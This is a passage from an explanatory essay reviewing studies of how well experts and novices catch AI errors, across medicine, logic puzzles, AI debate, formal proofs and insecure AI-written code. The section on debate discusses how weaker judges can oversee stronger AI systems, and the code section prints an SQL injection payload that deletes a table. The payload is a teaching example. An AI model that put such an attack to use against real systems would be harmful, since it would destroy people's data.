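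There are other reasons for caution. The group had only six readers, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after seeing where the effect was large, which makes it easier to find a large effect by chance. They also picked out the best readers by their unaided scores. Some of these readers were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse the second time with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not matter much because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but measuring skill on separate cases, as Yu and colleagues did with radiologists, is safer. Finally, the analysis covers only the cancers, so it doesn't show whether the skilled readers also sent fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests.

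The science writer Requarth (2026) cites the result in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* as evidence that experts are poor at noticing what influences them. The result is too fragile to support much on its own.

### Doctors with training in AI

The mammography software only marked areas of an image, whereas a chatbot can propose a diagnosis and argue for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the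 six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

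These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, and the cases were equally hard, physicians diagnosed about 62% of those three correctly, a drop of about 29 points. Some of those who were right had presumably recognised the error, while others may not have consulted the chatbot at all.

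In the trial, a medical degree and a course on AI did not reliably protect doctors from AI errors. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that in a separate trial by the same team, 58 physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The two trials may not be comparable, but even the physicians given flawed advice may have done better than they would have without AI.

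### Why skill may not help

It is hard to keep looking for rare errors. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) warned that computers had become so reliable that pilots were left watching displays for rare deviations, which it called a "classic vigilance task". People's attention drifts in such tasks, however much they know. If one AI answer in 200 is wrong and each takes five minutes to check properly, a person will spend almost 17 hours checking for every error they find, even if they catch them all. Experts' time is expensive, so a firm may be tempted to cut the hours they spend checking.

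Workers may also see little reason to check if nobody else cares. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. This explanation is less convincing for the lawyers who filed invented cases, because courts can sanction them, as Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* notes.

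Experts do not always miss rare errors, though. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them more alert than usual.

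Another pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in its purest form at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. When the bias did occur, people under time pressure seemed to follow the AI's error more closely.

AI errors also lack many of the signs that come with human ones. A junior colleague who is out of their depth may hesitate, misuse a term slightly or make a simple mistake on the same page, and an experienced supervisor learns to read more carefully after noticing these signs. A chatbot can write a false sentence with no change in tone, and it may cite a source for it.

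Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how citations affected 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered questions unaided, then saw an AI system's answers, which cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

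In 48 of the decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These physicians had examined the evidence, which may have led them away from the right answer. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's.

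Experts also get little feedback about the errors they miss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop trustworthy intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to learn from and they find out how their judgements turned out. A doctor who wrongly accepts an AI's diagnosis may never see the patient again. A missed error feels the same to the doctor as a correct answer, so years of uneventful checking can make doctors more confident without making them better at checking.

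Requarth describes a study showing that experts may not notice what influences them. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents, who averaged at least seven years' experience, were influenced by the false price as much as the students were. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

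### Necessary and sufficient

Defenders of the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence, because it shows that expertise is not sufficient for catching errors but does not show that it is unnecessary. When a pilot shuts down a healthy engine, it doesn't follow that a passenger could have done just as well. To show that expertise is unnecessary, researchers would need to find novices who catch errors.

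The experiments with pilots, teachers and physicians had no comparison group of laypeople, so they cannot show how much knowledge matters. The study of estate agents did have one, and it is the best evidence here that expertise sometimes adds nothing. But it measured whether a number swayed people's valuations, and nobody had to find a flaw in an answer.

Strictly speaking, expertise is not necessary for every error, as some of the average students in Shanghai showed. The harder question is how much it helps. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study gives some idea, because its radiologists had different amounts of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that they rated correctly was as follows:

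| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. That drop is larger than the 26-point gap between them and the inexperienced radiologists when the advice was wrong, so in this study the quality of the advice mattered more than experience. Experience still mattered a lot, because the three groups were almost equally accurate with correct suggestions, but with wrong ones the very experienced were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced. Since even the inexperienced readers were radiologists, the study may understate the difference between an expert and a layperson.

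If the second view is right, the benefit of more checking depends on why experts miss errors. If they miss them mainly because they don't look, getting them to look should help them more than it helps novices, as the first view also predicts. But if they recognise flaws and then defer to the AI, getting them to look helps less. With an R of 80%, raising L from 10% to 50% would increase the share of wrong answers rejected from 8% to 40% for an expert who acts on every flaw they recognise, but only from 2% to 10% for one who acts on a quarter of them. Urging such experts to trust themselves might help, but it could also lead them to reject more good advice, as the clinicians in the kidney trial often did.

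## The view that tools and outside sources can stand in for expertise

The man with the beans could have caught the error without learning any microbiology. If he had looked up green beans in a canning guide from a public food-safety agency, he would have found instructions to use a pressure canner, whereas the chatbot told him to boil the jars. Any careful reader can notice that the two instructions differ without knowing why boiling is unsafe.

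People who hold the third view think many errors are like this. R, the chance of recognising a flaw, depends partly on the reader's knowledge and partly on the other information they have in front of them. An aid that shows a novice what to expect of a correct answer, alongside the answer itself, can bring their R close to an expert's.

The man still has to know enough to think of consulting a guide, choose an accurate one and find the entry that applies to his jars. But choosing a guide is much easier than judging a recipe, because a layperson can look up an agency's credentials and track record. A food scientist supplied most of the expertise when writing the guide, and everyone who reads it can use that work.

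### Sources and quotations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping laypeople check an AI's answers. Their 162 participants, recruited online in the United States, reviewed details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the AI for plausible false ones.

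One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation from a language model. The researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer, but for some wrong answers it produced an explanation of why they were wrong instead.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught is

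c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6,

where acceptance is the share of all answers that they marked as correct. This gives the approximate figures in the last two columns.

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
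| AI explanation | 25 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

Laypeople who could read the source caught about three-quarters or more of the errors, on topics that most of them had probably never studied. For example, they could see the mismatch when the AI placed a study in Alberta and the article placed it in Scotland. People with the explanation caught far fewer errors. They also trusted the AI more than the other groups did, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 and 4.3.

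The aid mattered most for answers that were lists or summaries. People with the whole article were more accurate on these than people with the explanation. A summary may leave out something from a paragraph that someone who reads only a quotation never sees. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as a location, which a single quotation can confirm.

The participants had an easier job than many users because the researchers gave them the right article, written for the general public by a journalist or scientist. They also only had to judge whether the answer matched the article. Similarly, someone who looks up a legal citation can confirm that the case exists without being able to tell whether it supports the argument.

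GPQA, a 2023 set of hard science questions, shows how well people do when they have to find and understand the sources themselves. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access and ample time scored 34%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Participants answered questions rather than checking answers, and the questions were deliberately hard to look up. Still, someone who can't find the answer in these conditions would probably struggle to tell whether an AI had found it.

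AI models have since overtaken both groups. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which covers a subset of the questions, lists the top model's score as 95.45% in September 2026. A non-expert would now score much higher by copying that model than by searching the web, but copying catches none of the model's errors. A non-expert who overrode the model after a confusing search would probably introduce more errors than they fixed. Many experts might do no better, since experts missed about a third of the questions themselves.

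### Explanations

In the study of news articles, explanations made people worse at catching errors, but they helped in another experiment. For *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students in science and technology ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. Every student saw the AI's answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation or the probability that the AI gave to each option.

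| Aid | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI alone would have scored 60%, so only the students who had its explanations beat it. They followed more of its right answers and also made more correct overrides, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made them more trusting or more suspicious, one figure would have improved while the other got worse.

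Even these students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, and none of them were experts in logic, so the study doesn't show how much of an expert's advantage the explanations gave them. The advantage in accuracy is also better established than the advantage in correcting errors. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for both, which is probably a copying mistake.

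Explanations may work well for LSAT questions because everything a student needs to check them is on the page. To defend a wrong option, the AI has to misread the passage or make an invalid inference, and a student who reasons well can find the error. The people checking news articles could not do this because they had the explanation instead of the article, which left them nothing to test it against.

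The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which 100 students had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students who saw the AI's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences were not quite statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, reading or viewing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that students have trouble turning a verbal explanation back into shapes, but the AI models also differed from those used for the LSAT questions. In medicine, explanations have misled laypeople judging skin lesions.

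Explanations can mislead experts too, as Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found in *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of birdwatching. They classed 83 of the 136 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts, based on a test of six birds. Each person named the birds in 12 photographs, then saw an AI's suggestion with either a written description or three example photographs, and could change their answer. The AI misidentified half the birds.

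When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right name kept it more often than non-experts who had done the same, whichever kind of explanation they saw. But the example photographs strongly affected experts. They kept their right answer 57% of the time when at least two of the three photographs showed a species other than the one the AI had named, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the AI's species, apparently because the matching photographs made the wrong answer look well supported.

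Non-experts were no better at resisting wrong advice when the photographs did not match. But when the advice was right, mismatched photographs made them 26 percentage points less likely to adopt it. They seem to have noticed the inconsistency without being able to tell what it meant. The figures for wrong advice cover only birds that participants had already named correctly, so they can't show whether an explanation would reveal an error to someone who had no idea what the bird was.

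### Feedback and warnings

Users have less to do when they get feedback on past answers, because someone else does the checking. In the November 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, only people who saw the true answer after each conversation learned to resist an assistant that was always wrong. Feedback made an even bigger difference in an experiment where participants felt unsure about the last question. Without feedback, an assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90% of them, and one that had been wrong in all four persuaded 89%.

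These people could sometimes detect falsehoods. In the first conversation of two of the experiments, when they had no track record to judge the assistant by, an assistant that disagreed with them won them over 84% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 57% if it was arguing for the wrong one. But the people who resisted a false claim did not then treat the assistant as unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was bad.

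People who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly before the conversations, but they were just as easy to persuade. Among people who began with the right answer, those who were more confident were harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues' fitted model predicts that an assistant would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Relying on confidence is risky, however, because 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. That figure is probably higher than it would be for everyday questions, since the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

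Feedback needs a person or an event that reveals the truth soon enough to be useful. Where it exists, it mostly teaches people how far to trust the assistant in general. That was valuable in these experiments, because when an assistant is always wrong about two-option questions, the other option is always right. But knowing that a chatbot is wrong one time in 20, whether from feedback or a published error rate, doesn't show which answer to reject. Even right after seeing the assistant make four errors in a row, people still deferred to it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about.

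A description of where a model tends to fail could be more specific. Suppose the developer of the man's chatbot had warned users that it often gets the canning of low-acid vegetables wrong. That would have given him a reason to check the recipe only if he knew that green beans are low in acid. A warning about "canning vegetables" would have given him a reason even if he didn't know this. Either way, he would have needed the guide to find out what was wrong with the recipe. The radiologists who knew which findings their AI tool tended to get wrong could recheck them because they could also read the scans.

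An AI's own probabilities can serve as a warning about each answer. Cohen and colleagues used the results of the visual puzzles to calculate how well a simple rule would have done. The rule took the AI's answer when the AI clearly favoured one option, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who had seen the probabilities and decided for themselves. Under this rule, users don't have to judge when to trust the AI. But Cohen and colleagues applied it to answers they already had, and nobody has shown that it would do as well with new students. It would also be less useful on the LSAT questions, where ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

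### Debate before a lay judge

In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person who knows less than they do decides between them. A novice who can't think of an objection may still recognise a good one when one of the systems raises it. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

The first encouraging experiment used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. They could quote short passages, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were real.

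Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In 52% of the errors with a single human adviser, the adviser had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had good reason to point out. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

A few months later, stronger AI debaters did produce an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported that human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. People who read the whole story score about 89% on such questions, so debate almost made up for not having read it. Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for persuasiveness and tested them on AI judges, who became more accurate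 when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when a single adviser was.

However, these judges only lacked access to the story, and anyone could understand the decisive line once a debater had quoted it. A judge who doesn't know chemistry may not understand a quotation from a chemistry paper. Reviewing later experiments, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when debaters have no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

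A single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline, because real chatbots usually give the answer they rate as most likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could consult a strong model that was free to do this. The extra assistance the researchers designed for judges gave no overall advantage over just talking to the model.

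Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

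This is evidence that debate can help people with subjects they don't know, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so having everyone guess again at random would have gained almost nine of the 16 points. But people in another condition rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%, and a lay jury with this error rate would still accept about one wrong answer in three.

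Stronger AI could make debate more informative, as it did between 2023 and 2024, but it could leave the judge further behind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger AI. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

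### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest success for the third view is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, however fluent the argument is.

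A person who knows nothing about waves can run the checker and read the result. For mistakes in the steps of a proof, this almost fully replaces expertise, and it is more reliable than an expert reading hundreds of pages. It also avoids the vigilance problem described in the last section, because a computer applies the same checks to every line.

But the checker establishes only that the formal statement is true, and somebody has to judge whether it matches what people meant. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that every network of a certain type is secure, and the AI defines the type so strictly that no network belongs to it. Lean will accept the proof, since anything is true of every member of an empty class. Even a statement that looks like school arithmetic can mislead a reader who doesn't know Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops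 at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Judging the formal statement takes expertise, though usually much less than judging the proof. A famous conjecture may fill only a few lines, plus the definitions it relies on, and many mathematicians can compare the formal version with the original. An engineer with a private problem doesn't have many people who can make that comparison. Most questions people ask chatbots have no formal statement to check; for example, nobody has written down in logic what makes a bean recipe safe or a bakery's profit forecast sound.

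### Making the flaw visible

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a useful way to compare these aids. It analyses a person who questions an AI and checks its claims, and its guarantees depend on two rates for each round of checking: how often the check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If the rates are *a* and *b*, then

P(a wrong answer survives the check) ≤ a + b.

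Suppose the canning guide would fail to expose 1% of unsafe recipes and the man misreads it 5% of the time. At most 6% of unsafe recipes would get past him. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a good source is not enough. The web contained much of the knowledge needed for GPQA, but *b* was presumably high because the non-experts could not find it or did not understand it. Proof checking makes *a* almost zero for errors in the proof, but the user must still interpret the statement being proved.

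An aid can stand in for expertise if it turns a flaw in an AI's answer into something a novice can see, such as two texts that disagree, a faulty step in an argument or an error message. More text about the answer doesn't do this by itself. A novice programmer who asks a coding assistant for a security review can read the problems it lists but can't tell which ones it missed.

The right aid can reveal even an omission. If the woman planning her bakery had compared the forecast with an accountant's checklist of employment costs, she would have found a line for payroll tax and no matching figure in the forecast. She would not have needed to know about the tax beforehand, because the accountant who wrote the checklist did. The checklist would not help with a cost the accountant had forgotten, and it might even stop her from looking for one, as the fixed list of controls seems to have done in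 Seow's experiment.

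## Do novices fail to look or fail to recognise? Evidence from insecure code

When someone misses an error in a recipe or a forecast, it is hard to tell whether they skipped that part or read it and saw nothing wrong. Insecure code makes the two easier to separate. Programmers naturally check code by running it, which shows whether it works but not whether an attacker could misuse it. They can therefore put a lot of effort into checking without ever looking at the flaw.

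### Code that works but isn't secure

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a web page that adds students to a database. The database takes commands in a language called SQL, and the chatbot's program builds each command by joining pieces of text:

```
"INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"
```

If the teacher enters the name Ann and the age 20, the database receives this command and adds her to the table:

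```
INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('Ann', 20)
```

The teacher tries a few more names, finds them all in the table and puts the page online. Then a visitor enters this as a name:

```
Ann', 20); DROP TABLE students; --
```

The quotation mark after "Ann" ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as commands. It adds Ann, deletes the table and ignores whatever follows the two dashes. This attack is called SQL injection. Some databases don't run two commands at once, but attackers can exploit the same flaw in other ways. The usual defence is a prepared statement, in which the program sends the command with blanks and sends the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

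Both versions of the program add Ann correctly, so the teacher could not tell them apart from the tests. Trying the name O'Brien might have helped, because the apostrophe would have caused an error in the insecure version. But the teacher would still have had to recognise that the error was a sign of a security flaw and not only a problem with certain surnames.

Passing a test can reveal almost nothing about security. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 computing students, half of them with an AI assistant, to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Three of the researchers then searched the code for flaws. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.1 severe weaknesses each without the assistant and 2.2 with it. The averages were practically the same for functions that also passed the basic tests.

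One student accepted a suggested function that turned a shopping-list item into a line of text. It passed the basic tests but copied the item's name into a fixed-size space in memory without limiting its length. A short name such as "milk" would fit, but a very long one would overwrite whatever came next. The maximum length was defined near the top of the file the student was working in.

Current models still produce code like this. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected 380,800 programs from 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then tested whether each program did its job and whether it withstood attack. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that passed both tests than the oldest ones, but no family closed the gap between how much of its code worked and how much was also secure. Some of the newest models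 made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided, so upgrading does not guarantee better security.

The gap between working code and secure code can be large in bigger programs. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), researchers using the BaxBench benchmark successfully attacked around half of the AI-written web applications that worked correctly. On another benchmark, SusVibes, most of the AI agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

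Evidence about the small scripts that office workers might ask for is weaker. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) reports vulnerabilities in all nine scripts from three chatbots. But an AI tool reviewed the scripts, with instructions to list at most five problems in each. It listed exactly five for every script, and one of the 45 was in code that never runs, so some may be false alarms.

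### Participants who tested their code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how people handle insecure AI code. Forty-seven people, mostly students, worked on five short programming tasks. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, a model from before ChatGPT. The other 14 had no assistant. The last two columns of the table show how often people with and without security experience copied the assistant's output directly.

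| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without | Outputs copied, no security experience | Outputs copied, security experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Add a student to an SQL table | 36% | 50% | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

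On the SQL task, Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% (one person) of those without it. This widely quoted comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the paper's own breakdown of the results classes three of the 14 unassisted solutions as insecure. That would be 21%, and the difference between 36% and 21% would not be significant in such a small sample. The assistant probably did make things worse overall, since its users did worse on four of the five tasks.

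Individual participants' behaviour is more useful for telling the two failures apart. Participant 1008 had to write code that signs a message so that others can verify who sent it. The assistant's code didn't run at first, and the participant worked out from the error messages that it needed a library called ecdsa. They imported it, wrote tests that passed and submitted the code, but the signature was insecure. The most common flaw on this task was a poor source of random numbers, which can let an attacker work out the secret key. A signature made with a bad random number still passes an ordinary test, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed that flaw.

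This participant made an effort but did not look in the right place. They might not have needed much expertise to do better, because the assistant often chose libraries that were described as insecure in their documentation. But once the code worked, someone who didn't know that signatures depend on good random numbers had little reason to open the documentation.

Participant 1004 did think about security. The task was to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir", and the participant specifically asked the assistant to add this restriction. The assistant produced code that checked whether the file's address began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. But the address "/safedir/../private" also begins that way, and it leads outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one level". The flawed line was on the screen and was meant to add the restriction the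 participant had requested. This looks much more like a failure to recognise the flaw than a failure to look, although Perry and colleagues don't describe how closely the participant read the code.

People whose code was insecure also trusted the assistant more. On the file task, they rated their trust in it to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for assistant users whose code was secure. The secure group had only about four people, and everyone gave their ratings after finishing. Some people may not have checked the code because they trusted the assistant, but people who knew more about security may also have trusted it less because they could see its mistakes.

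### Milder results in C

Other early experiments found less harm. In the shopping-list study, students with the assistant wrote severe weaknesses at a rate per line at most 10% higher than those without it. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) tested 25 people, mostly graduate students, who each solved one problem with GitHub's Copilot and another without it. On the easier problem, the median security score was 82 out of 100 either way. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but the scores did not differ significantly on either problem.

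All of these tasks were in C, as was the one task in Perry and colleagues' study on which the assistant did no clear harm. Nobody in that study copied the assistant's C code, partly because it kept answering in other languages. The shopping-list students also had two weeks, while Perry and colleagues' participants had two hours. The studies' results may therefore differ more because of how much the assistant contributed than because of the people.

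Sandoval and colleagues traced where the 564 weaknesses in the assisted students' code came from. The students had typed 60% of the lines themselves, and these lines contained 63% of the weaknesses, so the assistant's lines were about as likely to be flawed as theirs. Another 16% of the weaknesses came from suggestions that students had accepted unchanged, and 20% from suggestions that they had edited. Students who edited a suggestion had looked at it, though some may only have renamed a variable, and they still left more than 100 weaknesses in the edited code.

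### Training and experience

If recognising these flaws takes security knowledge, people who have studied security should do better, and in Perry and colleagues' study they did a little better. Across all five tasks, participants who had never taken a security class had roughly half the odds of writing a secure solution (a coefficient of −0.65 in a logistic regression, p = 0.049). That result is barely significant, and on the C task participants who had never taken a class had higher odds. None of the single-task effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The analysis also combines people with and without the assistant, so it measures who writes secure code more than who catches an AI's mistakes.

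The copying rates come closer to measuring this. On the SQL task, people without security experience copied about a quarter of the assistant's outputs, while people with it copied one in 15. The gap was smaller on the encryption task, and there was none on the other three. Even the SQL result doesn't show that the experienced people recognised the flaw. They may have preferred to write their own code, and Perry and colleagues do not report how many of the uncopied outputs were secure. A low copying rate can hide false alarms, as the self-rated finance experts' low acceptance rate did.

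General programming experience may help too. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built part of a small web application in which users register, log in and save links. Some had no AI, while others had either the free or the paid version of Google's Gemini. The researchers checked the code for five common security problems, including SQL injection and poorly stored passwords. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, so Gemini did no obvious harm, but it did not make up for inexperience either.

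This complicates the idea that only security specialists can avoid security flaws. But anyone who has built websites for ten years has probably come across SQL injection, so years of programming may partly measure knowledge of these five problems. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 15 professional engineers completed security-related tasks with AI assistants, and their experience did not reliably predict how secure their work was. However, a sample that small could reveal only a strong relationship.

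### Professionals who knew that security counted

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers. The researchers said they would assess the code's security, so the developers knew that it had to do more than work. Each developer completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission.

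With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail task to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security, and no solution was fully secure with or without it.

Everyone made the same mistake on the connection task. When a program connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, rather like an identity card. The program should check that the certificate is genuine and that the name on it matches the intended server. Most developers' programs did the first check automatically, but none did the second, so an attacker with a genuine certificate for a different website could have posed as the server. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the program connects to the right server and works as expected.

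Few developers realised that anything was wrong. After each task they rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely, and they disagreed in only 11 of 88 ratings. Eight of those 11 came from people working without Copilot, some of whom may not have finished.

Only two developers raised security in their prompts to Copilot. One asked it to review the Gmail code "from a security perspective" and received sensible recommendations, such as encrypting stored credentials, but left the task without acting on them, either because they couldn't or because they didn't think it worth the time. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot corrected the flaw. Both developers had rated their own familiarity with security as high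 or very high. This fits the idea that knowledge helps people know where to look, but two people are too few to establish it.

Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of developers' backgrounds on the security of their code. This is weaker evidence against expertise than it sounds, because some flaws appeared in every solution and others in only two or three, which left too little variation to compare developers. The main exception was the choice of security protocol, where 37 developers used an outdated or unspecified one and seven did not. Developers who had used the programming tools for that task before tended to do better, but the difference was not significant.

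The same developers' experience did predict whether their Gmail code worked, so knowing how to get a program running evidently differs from knowing how to secure it.

### Asking for a security review

One of these developers got a flaw fixed just by asking, which required no knowledge of certificates. To test whether this would work more widely, the researchers returned to 38 of the saved Copilot conversations and added a message asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices".

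On the connection task, Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 protocol flaws and the one program that accepted any certificate. Of the programs that lacked a name check, it added one to 42% and recommended one for almost half of the rest, leaving about a third with neither. On the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the protections that all the programs lacked. One of these was a code that links each permission request to the session that started it, which prevents an attacker from inserting their own request.

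This lets a novice remove some flaws with little effort, and it does not depend on L or R as defined earlier, because the novice neither finds nor recognises the flaws. But the novice still cannot tell whether Copilot has fully repaired a program or only improved it. The researchers also ran the reviews themselves, and did not report whether any of the changes broke working code. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may well repair more.

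Automated scanners are another possible substitute for expertise, but they performed poorly in these studies. Asare and colleagues tested CodeQL, a widely used scanner, on sample programs with known vulnerabilities, and it found none of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of code written by Copilot in which CodeQL found the weakness of interest in 18% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 74%.

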